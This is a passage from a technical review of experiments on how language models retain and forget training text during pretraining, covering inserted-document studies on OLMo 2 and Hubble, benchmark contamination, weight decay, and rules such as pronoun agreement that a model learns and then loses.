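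- a false account of an invented Beatles pianist, Gizmo Harrington
- a string of random characters

The four models from each seed had exactly the same weights up to step 199, so any later difference between them must come from the changed row.

To measure memory of a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the model that saw it with the model from the same seed that saw the other Beatles passage. The twin would be a poor comparison here, because it differs in the whole 1,024-token row rather than just in the passage. By the end of training, models with a changed row differed from their twins by 0.052 nats even on a passage they had never seen. (A nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural.)

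Fifty steps after the exposure, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better, by 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. The advantage appeared in all eight seeds. An advantage of 0.039 nats raises the probability of a typical token by only 4%, but over 194 tokens it makes the whole passage about 1,900 times as probable.

At the last step, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for either passage, but only the Harrington result is evidence of fading. For Harrington, the smallest advantage that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.025 nats. The early advantage was 0.039 nats, so the experiment would probably have detected it if it had persisted in full. For Nicol, the smallest such advantage was 0.079 nats, almost twice the early advantage, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage that had not faded at all.

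Even that result doesn't show that the whole gain disappeared. The final estimate for Harrington was 0.0095 nats, about a quarter of the early advantage. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.03, so the model could have kept anywhere from none to about 70% of the advantage. The line for the 1B OLMo model would leave 29% after the 2.4 billion tokens in between, which is well within that range.

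The model had also processed only about 52 million tokens by step 200, when models of this size mostly imitate short word patterns. It may have learned which words tend to appear together rather than anything about a pianist. The test used only one pair of passages, and the researchers added the measurement after seeing their main results.

However, the changed row had a lasting effect on the weights. The distance between the weights of a Harrington model and its twin was 1.4 after fifty steps and 237 at the end, which is 44% of the usual distance between models from different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far, so a large and permanent change in the weights is not evidence that a model still remembers the text that caused it.

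*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how the effect of a single exposure fades by placing copies of documents at different points in the training of an OLMo 2 model and scoring them every 1,000 updates, alongside a control model. The effect of one copy fell to 68% of its highest measured value after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper bounds because the first measurement came about 500 updates after the exposure on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

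Between those points, the effect falls by roughly 50 percentage points for each tenfold increase in updates. This decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as in OLMo, though the learning rate was also falling throughout the run. The fading was not visible from the final checkpoint alone. Early copies had a stronger initial effect but more time to fade, so by the end of training they were about as detectable as late ones.

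## How repetition, timing and learning rate decide what lasts

The gain from seeing a fact once fades roughly with the logarithm of further training. How large the gain is at first and how fast it fades depend on when in the run the exposure comes, largely because the learning rate changes during training. At a high learning rate, a document changes the weights a lot, but so does all the later text.

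### Early and late documents in OLMo 2

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, these two effects almost exactly cancel. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of base training for OLMo 2 1B, which had already processed four trillion. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the 23,852 updates in this stage. The team matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one of each pair to insert. They compared their run with the Allen Institute's own run of this stage, which used the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

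The timing results come from 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that were new to the model, with one insertion per pair. For each inserted document, the team calculated the difference in its log-probability per token between the two models and subtracted the same figure for its partner. The subtraction matters because arXiv papers that neither model had seen also gained 0.042 nats per token, more than the 0.023 that came from a paper's own insertion. They probably gained because about 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv.

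The team scored the documents at 69 checkpoints from these two runs and a third with the data in a different order. The average effect was within 0.0011 nats of zero just before insertion, then jumped after insertion and began to fall. The table compares the earliest and latest insertions.

| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, relative to the start of the stage | above 83% | below 17% |
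| Effect at the first checkpoint after insertion (nats per token) | 0.0843 | 0.0217 |
| Share of that effect left at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Effect at the end (nats per token) | about 0.018 | about 0.018 |

The final checkpoint shows only the initial effect multiplied by the share that survives. Someone who tested only that checkpoint would find both groups equally well remembered, and might conclude that the model had forgotten nothing.

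The cancellation is a coincidence of this schedule. If the learning rate had stayed constant, early and late documents would probably have started with similar gains, and the late ones would have ended higher because their gains had less time to fade. The cancellation isn't exact even with this schedule. The average final effect over all 4,832 pairs is 0.022, so documents inserted in the middle must have ended slightly higher than those at either end.

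Documents inserted late kept more of their effect partly because less training followed them, but the low learning rate also seems to have slowed the fading. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had about 2,000 updates left on average and kept 82% of their effect. Across all insertion times, documents kept only 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 updates. The researchers caution that the time of insertion also fixed a document's place in the data mixture, so they can't separate the effect of that place from the effect of the learning rate.

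Repetition had a simpler effect. The team inserted some arXiv papers several times, and the final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final effect (nats per token) | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.328 | 0.726 |

One copy makes a typical token about 2% more probable, while 32 copies make it about twice as probable. This supports the assumption that gains from separate exposures add up, at least over this range.

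Fine-tuning weakened the effect of inserted documents less than the rest of the annealing stage did. After the full official recipe, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect from a single insertion remained. But the effects on individual pairs before and after the recipe correlated at only 0.32, so the model retained partly different documents afterwards.

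### The same texts in different quarters of training

The OLMo 2 experiment covers barely the last 1% of training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied when models saw certain texts over whole training runs. They trained models on web text and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, some as many as 256 times. In six runs of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, they inserted these texts only during one half or one quarter of training.

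When all the inserted copies of the texts came in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. When they all came in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on the same number of copies spread over the whole run. Tests of intermediate checkpoints showed that models could lose the texts once the insertions stopped.

A text with 256 copies in one quarter of training appears about every 100 million tokens, often enough for gains to accumulate. Training continued for another 75 billion tokens after the first quarter. The line fitted to the 1B OLMo model reaches zero after about 40 billion tokens, so a complete loss is roughly consistent with that line, although the two models and their data differ.

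The learning rate in these runs peaked at 0.0004 and followed a cosine curve down to 0.00004, so it was about six times as high on average in the first quarter as in the last. Early texts must therefore have had a stronger initial effect per copy, as in OLMo 2, but here this did not make up for the extra fading.

Wei and colleagues also compared models with eight billion parameters trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same number of copies of the inserted texts in each. On nearly all tests, the model trained on more tokens remembered those texts less well. The gaps between copies were five times as long, so each gain had more time to fade before the next copy. The number of times a fact appears is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will remember it unless the size of the corpus is also known.

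At high levels of repetition, the 8B model recalled a person's details from the name alone better after training on paraphrases of the person's biography than after training on the same number of identical copies. That kind of recall matters more for answering factual questions than the ability to continue a passage word for word.

### Benchmark questions repeated up to 144 times

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model benefits from seeing test questions during training. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks and their correct answers into the training data, then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on similar questions they had held back. The difference measures how much the model remembers of the inserted questions.

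They express the length of training in multiples of the *Chinchilla amount*, about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 124 million parameters, that is about 2.5 billion tokens. The name comes from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, whose developers had worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Many current models train on far more than their Chinchilla amount. The original OLMo 7B, for example, trained on 17.5 times as much.

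With exactly the Chinchilla amount of training data, a few copies of a question were enough to raise scores. The 124-million-parameter model correctly answered 42% of the questions held out of training, 48% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. The advantage shrank as training grew longer. Twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points when spread over a run of twice the Chinchilla amount, but made no detectable difference over a run of 15 times that amount.

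To find out whether forgetting was the reason, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla amounts and then trained the model on ordinary text:

- After one more Chinchilla amount, every level of repetition still improved accuracy.
- After five more, the researchers found no remaining difference, even for questions with 144 copies.

Forgetting continued only when the model kept training on new text. When they instead trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off and some of the advantage remained. This may explain why Toneva and colleagues found so many pictures that their networks never forgot, since those networks also saw the same data in every epoch.

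A later experiment casts some doubt on complete forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the test in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage after five further Chinchilla amounts. They say the original experiment also found a remaining advantage, but the original paper reports no difference in accuracy at that point. In the repeated test, questions with four copies also kept an advantage, while those with 12 or 36 did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, which could also have affected the result for 144 copies.

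Spacing also mattered. In runs with copies scattered at random, the advantage was smallest for questions whose copies happened to fall early. It was largest for questions whose copies were spread most evenly through training, larger even than for those with copies clustered near the end. In Hubble, however, insertions in the last quarter beat insertions throughout training. That comparison is more extreme because Hubble packs every copy into the last quarter, whereas random scattering rarely produces such a cluster.

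The same team tested larger models by resuming training from OLMo checkpoints. Training on four copies of every question in four benchmarks raised the 7B model's accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more updates, or about 100 billion tokens, 87% of that increase had disappeared. The researchers could no longer detect any advantage on two of the benchmarks, and about two points remained on the other two. The 1B model showed the same pattern but forgot 5.9 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two models' sizes. If that relationship holds more widely, larger models need proportionally more new text to forget an example.

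### How weight decay shrinks past updates

Part of the fading comes from *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update to keep weights from growing too large. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer, this pull is separate from the change computed from the new batch. Bordt and colleagues used this separation to calculate how much of an old update remains in the weights.

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, γₜ the learning rate at update *t*, λ the strength of weight decay and gₜ the direction of change that AdamW computes from recent batches. The first update multiplies the old weights by a number just below one and then adds the new change:

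θ₁ = (1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − γ₁g₁

The second update does the same to θ₁, which already contains the first change:

θ₂ = (1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − (1 − γ₂λ)γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂

The first change, γ₁g₁, has now shrunk by the factor (1 − γ₂λ). A third update shrinks it by (1 − γ₃λ) as well, and so on. By update *T*, the share of the change from update *t* that remains is the product of all the later factors:

share remaining = (1 − γₜ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

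The logarithm of 1 − *x* is never greater than −*x*, so the product has a simple upper limit:

share remaining ≤ exp(−λ × sum of the later learning rates)

The share of an earlier change that remains therefore falls to ε or less once the number of later updates reaches log(1/ε) / (λ × average learning rate), where λ is the weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each update leaves 99.997% of every earlier change, so the share falls to half after about 23,000 updates and to 1% after about 154,000.

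In this calculation, the learning rate at the time of an update sets the size of the change, and later learning rates determine how fast that change shrinks. During annealing, the factors that shrink earlier changes approach one, so the last updates of a run lose almost nothing. This is the same trade-off as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

Models forget much faster than weight decay alone predicts. Bordt and colleagues took the 124-million-parameter model right after the benchmark questions were inserted and continued training it with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget faster, over about a hundred updates at the strongest setting and tens of thousands at the weakest. At every setting, the model's advantage on the questions inserted 144 times disappeared faster than the formula predicts.

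With Hubble's published learning rates and a weight decay of 0.1, the formula predicts that between about 35% and 53% of each change from the first quarter of training remains in the final weights. Yet the final model did not retain the texts from that quarter.

The formula misses most of the forgetting because it only tracks how much each old update shrinks. Later updates to the same weights can also cancel an old update's effect, even though the old update is still part of the sum. If one update raises a weight by 0.010 and a later one lowers it by 0.008, four-fifths of the first update's effect on that weight is gone, even without decay. Bordt and colleagues found that their model still forgot with weight decay turned off. This kind of overwriting is the most likely cause, although their experiment doesn't test it directly.

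The formula can also underestimate what lasts. An early batch affects every later update, because each update depends on the weights at that moment. A document could therefore still affect the model after its direct contribution has shrunk to nothing.

Bordt and colleagues nevertheless suggest that forgetting is at least as fast as the formula predicts, and they apply the formula to training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They estimate that the direct contributions from the first 40% of the original OLMo 7B's training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end, as had those from the first 10% of training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The Llama estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1.

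These percentages apply to single examples. A model may lose the direct effect of an article about Canberra that it read in the first tenth of training, but it will have read many others about the city since. The estimates therefore matter mainly for rare facts, which may be mentioned only early in a run. They come from one small model and from benchmark questions copied word for word, and the researchers warn that random strings or other unique text may behave differently.

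### Fewer active units in later checkpoints

If the learning rate were all that mattered, training late in a run would always do less harm to old knowledge. The concentration of activity in fewer units that Kim and colleagues found may work against this. Their measure, *knowledge entropy*, describes how evenly a model spreads activity over the units of its feed-forward networks. For each layer, they average the size of each unit's activity over a sample of text and divide by the total to get the unit's share, *p*. The entropy of the layer is then:

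entropy = −(sum over units of *p* × log *p*)

The model's figure is the sum of the figures for its layers. In a hypothetical layer of four equally active units, each unit's share of the activity is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If one unit accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, the entropy falls to 0.94, the same as for about 2.6 equally active units.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo 1B and 7B, most sharply in the last layer. Checkpoints with lower entropy lost more of their performance on general tests when trained further on new text, with a correlation of −0.96. This correlation alone is weak evidence that lower entropy causes forgetting, because anything that rises or falls steadily during pretraining, such as the number of tokens processed, would also correlate strongly with forgetting.

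The experiment that strengthened the less active units is better evidence, because it changed the activity directly. When the researchers weakened those units instead, forgetting increased. But low entropy is at most part of the explanation, because the strengthened model still fell short of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

Kim and colleagues note that they did not test forgetting during pretraining. Their result therefore applies most directly when someone resumes training a finished model. In an ordinary pretraining run, the falling learning rate could offset the loss of active units.

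### Whether early or late exposure lasts longer

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) tests OLMo-2 13B, a larger model from the same family as the one used at KTH. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a training text and checked whether it produced the rest. Text from the final cooldown was significantly easier to extract than text from earlier in training, even though the model had seen the earlier text more often.

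This seems to contradict the finding that early and late documents end up equal. The next table lists what each team compared.

| Source | Early exposure | Late exposure | Measure | Better remembered at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | Start of the annealing stage | End of the annealing stage | Log-probability | About equal |
| Wei and colleagues | First quarter of the run | Last quarter of the run | Log-probability, choices and generated text | Late |
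| Bordt and colleagues | Copies mostly early in the run | Copies mostly late in the run | Accuracy on test questions | Late, but evenly spread copies did best |
| *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* | Before the cooldown | During the cooldown | Extraction of training text | Late |

Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "early". Every document in the KTH experiment was introduced during the annealing stage, so all would count as late in the 13B comparison. A text from the first months of pretraining is followed by trillions of tokens of further training, most of them at a high learning rate, while one from the start of annealing is followed by at most 50 billion, at a falling rate. The model can therefore forget most of the earlier text and still keep a fifth of the later one.

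The learning-rate schedule explains more of this. As the learning rate falls, new text has a smaller initial effect on the model, but a larger share of that effect survives to the end of training. The model remembers early and late text equally well only if these two changes cancel out, and there is no reason to expect that in other runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model is close to a test of a constant learning rate, because its rate hardly changed until the last tenth of training. They watermarked some of the training text by adding faint random noise to the model's input, then checked whether the noise had left a trace. Later watermarks were easier to detect, as we would expect if traces fade while the learning rate is constant.

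The choice of measure probably matters less, because Wei and colleagues used both extraction and log-probability measures and still found that late insertions lasted better. The two kinds of measure can disagree, though. Extraction requires the model to get a whole run of tokens right, so it can miss gains that are visible in log-probabilities. When developers averaged the weights of several versions of OLMo-2 13B, the averaged model's loss suggested weaker memorisation, yet training text was often easier to extract from it than from any of the originals.

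The advantage of late text in the 13B model could also come from differences between the texts, since developers choose cooldown data separately from the rest of the corpus and some of it may be easier to memorise. The coin flips at KTH and the random assignment of texts in Hubble remove this problem, but neither team inserted the same documents at the same updates under two different learning-rate schedules. Doing so would show directly how much of the advantage comes from annealing and how much from the text being recent.

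## Experiments in which a learned rule loses to a commoner pattern

Fading can explain how a model loses a fact that its training text rarely repeats. But a competing answer could displace even a right answer that the text keeps supporting. Testing this requires a right answer with steady evidence in the training text and a known competitor. Li and Sreedhar (2026) built such a test in *Natural Ungrokking*, using the grammatical rule that the pronoun after a girl's name should be "she".

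### A pronoun rule that appears and collapses

Their model has 11.5 million parameters and trains for 4,400 steps, or about 288 million tokens. They tested it on two kinds of item:

- *Conflict items* set the rule against a habit. After "Sue cried because", the rule calls for "she", but "he" is the commoner pronoun in the corpus.
- *Control items*, such as "Tom cried because", have the same answer, "he", under both the rule and the habit.

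The model gets an item right if it gives the correct pronoun a higher probability than the other one.

Li and Sreedhar trained nine models on each of two corpora, using three amounts of unique text and three random seeds. The first corpus, TinyStories, consists of simple children's stories in which "she" follows a feminine cue within 16 tokens about once every 600 tokens. The second is filtered web text, where their counter found too few such cases to measure.

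All nine TinyStories models kept the rule. Of the nine web models, seven learned it and then lost it, and two never learned it. In the web run described most fully, accuracy on conflict items reached 0.94 by step 925 and was near zero by step 3,500, while accuracy on control items ended at 1.00. The mixture of training text stayed the same throughout, so it continued to include evidence for the rule. The drop in accuracy on conflict items was not visible in the training loss.

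The test has only 12 held-out conflict items. The other two web runs with the full amount of text ended at an accuracy of 0.17, or two items out of 12. One of the paper's tables lists all three runs as unstable, because their accuracy moved by at least 0.2 near the end of training, while another lists all three as displaced. The final accuracy is therefore less certain than the fall. Accuracy rose and collapsed in the same way on a larger test with 864 items and new sentence patterns.

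### Evidence that the habit displaced the rule

Li and Sreedhar tracked the average margin of "she" over "he" on the girl-name prompts. In the three main web runs, it peaked between 1.1 and 1.9 nats, which made "she" about three to seven times as probable as "he". In two of the runs, the margin fell below zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. The third run's margin was too weak to pass a check they had set in advance. The learning rate did not start falling until step 3,080, so annealing did not trigger the collapse.

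The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and Sreedhar measured the average margin and the accuracy on the same held-out conflict items. When most of the answers flipped, the average margin was almost certain to cross zero. The margin also does not show whether "she" became less probable or "he" became more probable.

The control items give better evidence for displacement. If the model had lost the whole construction, it should also have started making mistakes after "Tom cried because". Instead, it made mistakes only where the rule and the habit lead to different pronouns, and there it chose the pronoun that fits the habit. However, a model that always chose "he" would also get every control item right, so these items can't show that the model still distinguished Sue from Tom.

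The early success on conflict items could also have come partly from a tendency to predict "she" after any name. A model that predicted "she" after every name at first and "he" after every name later would produce the same rise and collapse. The control check doesn't exclude this, because it requires high accuracy at the end of training but not when accuracy on conflict items peaked. Control accuracy on the web was still climbing during the collapse.

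Another measurement suggests that the rule was weak in the web models from the start. Li and Sreedhar tried to read the gender of the name from the model's last layer at the point where it predicts the pronoun. While the web models were following the rule, they succeeded only 50% to 64% of the time, when chance is 50%. On TinyStories they succeeded about 95% of the time.

Even on TinyStories, the margin shrank from a peak of 14–22 nats to 2.4–4.8 nats by the end. Accuracy stayed perfect because "she" was still at least 11 times as probable as "he".

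### Turning the evidence against a rule

The two corpora differ in many ways besides the frequency of the rule. To isolate frequency, Li and Sreedhar edited TinyStories. They changed a fraction of the "she" tokens after girls' names to "he" and left the rest of the text alone.

| Share of "she" changed to "he" | Cases for the rule per case against it | Final margin (nats) | Runs that kept the rule |
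| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.9 | +3.68 | 3 of 3 |
| 43.7% | 1.04 | +0.27 | 1 of 3 |
| 64.5% | 0.49 | −0.38 | 0 of 3 |
| 100% | 0.02 | −2.99 | 0 of 3 |

The more evidence the researchers reversed, the lower the margin fell. They excluded the 64.5% result under a rule set in advance, because the edit had also damaged the models' choice between "a" and "an" in two of the three runs. The other three results still follow the same order.

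They then repeated the experiment with a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel sound, this time changing "an" to "a". Unedited TinyStories has 485,862 cases that follow this rule and 20,731 that break it.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Cases for the rule per case against it | Final accuracy before nouns | Final accuracy before adjectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
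| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within 0.05 of its original level at every dose. This is the strongest support for the claim that a rule's survival depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, since all six versions come from one corpus.

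Runs on a corpus where every "an" has become "a" are weaker evidence about forgetting, because a model that writes "a apple" has learned that corpus correctly. Accuracy in those runs never rose above 0.16, so the models never learned a rule that they could then lose. Li and Sreedhar report that the rule emerged and then collapsed at the 66.7% dose, which is closer to what happened to pronouns on the web.

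Each edit also turns an example of the rule into a counterexample, so the edits do more than make the rule rare. Li and Sreedhar point to other studies in which researchers only removed the direct examples of a construction, and models still learned it from related text.

### Adding evidence back

Li and Sreedhar next tried to make the pronoun rule survive training on web text. They inserted documents in which "she" follows girls' names and "he" follows boys' names, and removed an equal amount of other text. They varied the frequency of these examples from 1% to 300% of the frequency at which the rule survives on TinyStories.

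None of the 12 runs recovered the rule while also passing the control check. One run got 92% of the conflict items right, but it failed the check because it had started to favour "she" after boys' names too. The average final margin rose from −0.52 without the insertions to +0.16 at the 100% dose, then fell to −0.28 at 300%.

The paper's abstract describes support of up to 450 times the level that sustains the rule. That number compares ratios of supporting to opposing cases rather than frequencies. At the 100% dose, the inserted names had 3,565 cases for the rule for every case against it, about 450 times the ratio of 7.9 in unedited TinyStories.

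About a third of each dose had arrived after the collapse, so the researchers also tried inserting a full dose within the first 2,400 steps. The three runs ended at 0.17, 0.36 and 0.66. One run got every conflict item right while the documents were being inserted but lost the rule after the insertions stopped, much as the gains from invented facts fade after the last exposure.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that a learned capability is easy to destroy and hard to restore. Measurements inside the web models fit this. When they replaced one component's output in an early checkpoint with its output from the final checkpoint, a single swap could reproduce at least half of the fall in the margin. When they put an early output into the final checkpoint instead, no single swap recovered more than 38% of the fall.

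But the two corpus edits differ in more than direction. To destroy the rule, the researchers changed pronouns after the same names they used in the test. To restore it, they deliberately used other names, so the model had to carry the rule over to the tested names. They also worked in a different corpus and added whole documents instead of changing existing ones. A true reversal would change "he" to "she" after the tested names in the web text. Until someone tries that, we can't rule out that the asymmetry partly reflects how hard it is for a small model to generalise across names.

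### Twelve failed predictions

Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions, each before examining the data it covered. Of these, 22 came true, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or an edit did not pass its own checks. The table lists the failures, two of which share a row.

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Limiting the amount of unique text would be enough to displace the rule | It was not |
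| On the web, rules with more support would end with higher accuracy | True with the full text (rank correlation +0.80), reversed with less text (−0.50) |
| The two gender rules would have the least support on the web | Two other rules had less |
| Every web run would end below 50% on conflict items | One ended at 77% |
| Inserting evidence at 100% or 300% of the TinyStories frequency would restore the rule (two predictions) | Neither dose did |
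| More inserted evidence would steadily raise the margin | The highest dose did worse than the one below it |
| Inserting the evidence early would restore the rule | It did not |
| "An" would survive when cases for and against were about equal | Accuracy fell below 80% in all three runs |
| The heaviest "an" edit would also ruin its control items | They stayed at 94% or above |
| Which public models would be borderline cases | The list was wrong |
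| How far the rule would fall in the smallest Pythia model | Missed by 0.008 |

Some of these failures are narrow, but the ones about support are a real problem for the theory. Li and Sreedhar can tell which rules in their test survive, but not yet how much evidence a rule needs. Their counter recognised only single-token names, so it missed all the girls' names in the web vocabulary. It put the ratio of cases for the pronoun rule to cases against it at 6.9 in the web text, while a simpler count of adjacent tokens put it at 0.46.

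The names that the researchers used for the insertions add to the doubt, because in the unedited web text they had 1.7 cases for the rule per case against it, and the rule still collapsed. On TinyStories, a ratio of 1.04 was enough to keep the final margin slightly positive. The ratio needed to preserve the rule may therefore be higher in some corpora than in others. The researchers have trained 18 more runs from new seeds and set them aside unexamined for a later replication.

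### Larger models and rarer rules

The same test gives clearer results on public models. Li and Sreedhar applied it to checkpoints of OLMo 1B and five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All six models learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest Pythia models then lost it, the 70-million-parameter one most completely, but Pythia models with 410 million or more parameters showed no such collapse. In the models that lost the rule, accuracy on control items stayed at or near its maximum throughout, which rules out a simple swing from "she" to "he".

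All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so the pronoun rule was equally common for each of them. The larger ones needed less evidence to keep it, just as larger models needed fewer repetitions to learn invented biographies. A model with seven billion parameters may therefore keep common rules and lose rarer ones that nobody has tested, but this is a guess because Li and Sreedhar tried their corpus edits only at 11.5 million parameters.

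Larger models are not immune to a commoner pattern for a time. Dahiya and Blondin, who traced a temporary failure in choosing between two names, found the dip in Pythia models with 410 million and one billion parameters too. It came at step 2,000 in the first and step 1,000 in the second. Large models also develop machinery that favours common words. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* describes such a development in Pythia 12B, where a few unusually active dimensions begin to specialise in frequent tokens from about step 3,000. (*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) does not test whether they displace rarer answers.)

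### Which abilities collapse in a small model

A companion study by the same researchers shows how selective these losses are. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a model of the same size on text similar to TinyStories and gave it a wider set of tests. Three of the eight tests of sentence structure rose to a peak between steps 180 and 2,130, then fell in all five seeds:

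| Test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

All five seeds show the same falls, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In two further runs, the researchers restored earlier activity in the first three layers of the final model, which raised accuracy on the end-of-sentence test by 38 and 23 percentage points. The attention head that mattered most differed between the two runs.

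Most tests of individual words and their associations showed no such collapse. A fact is more like an association between words than a rule about sentence structure, so this is some evidence that the result doesn't extend to facts. But the associations in children's stories are probably common ones, and models may lose rare facts more easily.

### In-context learning that fades with training

In an earlier experiment, models learned a general skill and then came to rely on memory instead. The skill was *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label.

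During training, every character kept the same label, and examples of the ninth character always appeared among the first eight. The model could therefore copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training. To find out which it was doing, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random, so remembered labels no longer helped. They trained most of their models for 50 million steps. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept improving. A previous study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and would have suggested that the ability to use labels in the prompt lasts.

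The decline was gentler in models with wider layers, but adding more layers made no consistent difference. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two strategies compete for space inside the model, since a wider model has more room for both.

Later work complicates that explanation. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning is a hybrid in which the model has memorised which label belongs to the character but can output it only if the label appears somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies use the same second layer of a two-layer model, and changes in the first layer cause the switch. The hybrid strategy also helps in-context learning to form. But Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that the parts of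 their small model that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent, so competition for space may not be necessary.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a simpler account, in which the model can lose its ability to do new tasks without anything displacing it. Training always moves the model towards memorising its training tasks, but a rough version of the memorised solution happens to work on new tasks too. As the fit becomes more exact, the model loses that general ability.

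These experiments show that a model can lose an ability while its training loss improves and its data stays the same. Memory for individual labels replaced a general pattern here, so the results don't support the idea that general patterns always replace particular facts.

### Tasks that get worse during pretraining

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for similar losses in language models trained on ordinary text. They tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse. They tested the models at eight checkpoints, and the largest model got worse at eight of the tasks during training.

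Several of the tasks offer an unusual right answer and a familiar wrong one. One prompt asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", then gives the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". As training continued, the models became more likely to complete it with "fonder".

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is closer to factual recall. For a question about what to take for a viral infection, the true answer is rest and fluids, and a false one is antibiotics. On both multiple-choice versions, accuracy fell with further training, and faster in larger models. This decline is consistent with popular errors displacing true answers. But Michaelov and Bergen measured average accuracy, so their results don't show how many questions went from right to wrong, or whether the false answer's probability rose in those cases.

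Model size had the opposite effect in the pronoun experiment, where larger models kept the rule. The tasks may explain the difference. In ordinary text, "she" is a likely word after "Sue cried because", so a model with more capacity can learn both the rule and the habit. But that quotation seldom ends with "heavy" in ordinary text, so a model that predicts the text better will predict "fonder" more strongly. Michaelov and Bergen also caution that their choice of tasks may have produced the link with size.

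If this explanation is right, a larger model should be better at keeping a rare fact that the corpus consistently states correctly, but more likely to learn an error that appears in the corpus more often than the truth.

### Whether displacement also happens to single facts

These experiments tested rules, so applying their results to facts is an inference. No published experiment appears to track individual facts during pretraining as a model switches from the right answer to a more common wrong one, and show that it switched because the wrong answer grew stronger. The competition is also broader for a rule than for a fact, since pronouns throughout the corpus reinforce the habit of writing "he", while "Sydney" competes with "Canberra" only in certain contexts.

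There is good evidence that, by the end of training, models can prefer common answers to rarer ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems whose answers were either correct or followed a consistent but false system. When 60% of the answers followed the false system, the models preferred its answers in 72% of test pairs. When 80% did, they preferred its answers in 90%.

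This can happen even when all the training text is true. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented associations that share most of their words. For example, many prompts of one form might lead to answer A, while a rarer prompt that differs by one token leads to B. The models often answered A to the rare prompt too. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of A prompts to B prompts, which ranged from 2 to 100, and it was higher in larger models. The researchers tested only the finished models, so they can't tell whether a model that answered A had answered B earlier in training.

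Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, ran a similar experiment and tested the models after every pass through the data. Early in training, the models usually gave the common wrong answer to almost every rare prompt, but the rate of this error later fell to zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that the common associations account for most of the loss at first, and that once the model has learned them, the remaining errors come mainly from the rare ones and training begins to correct those errors.

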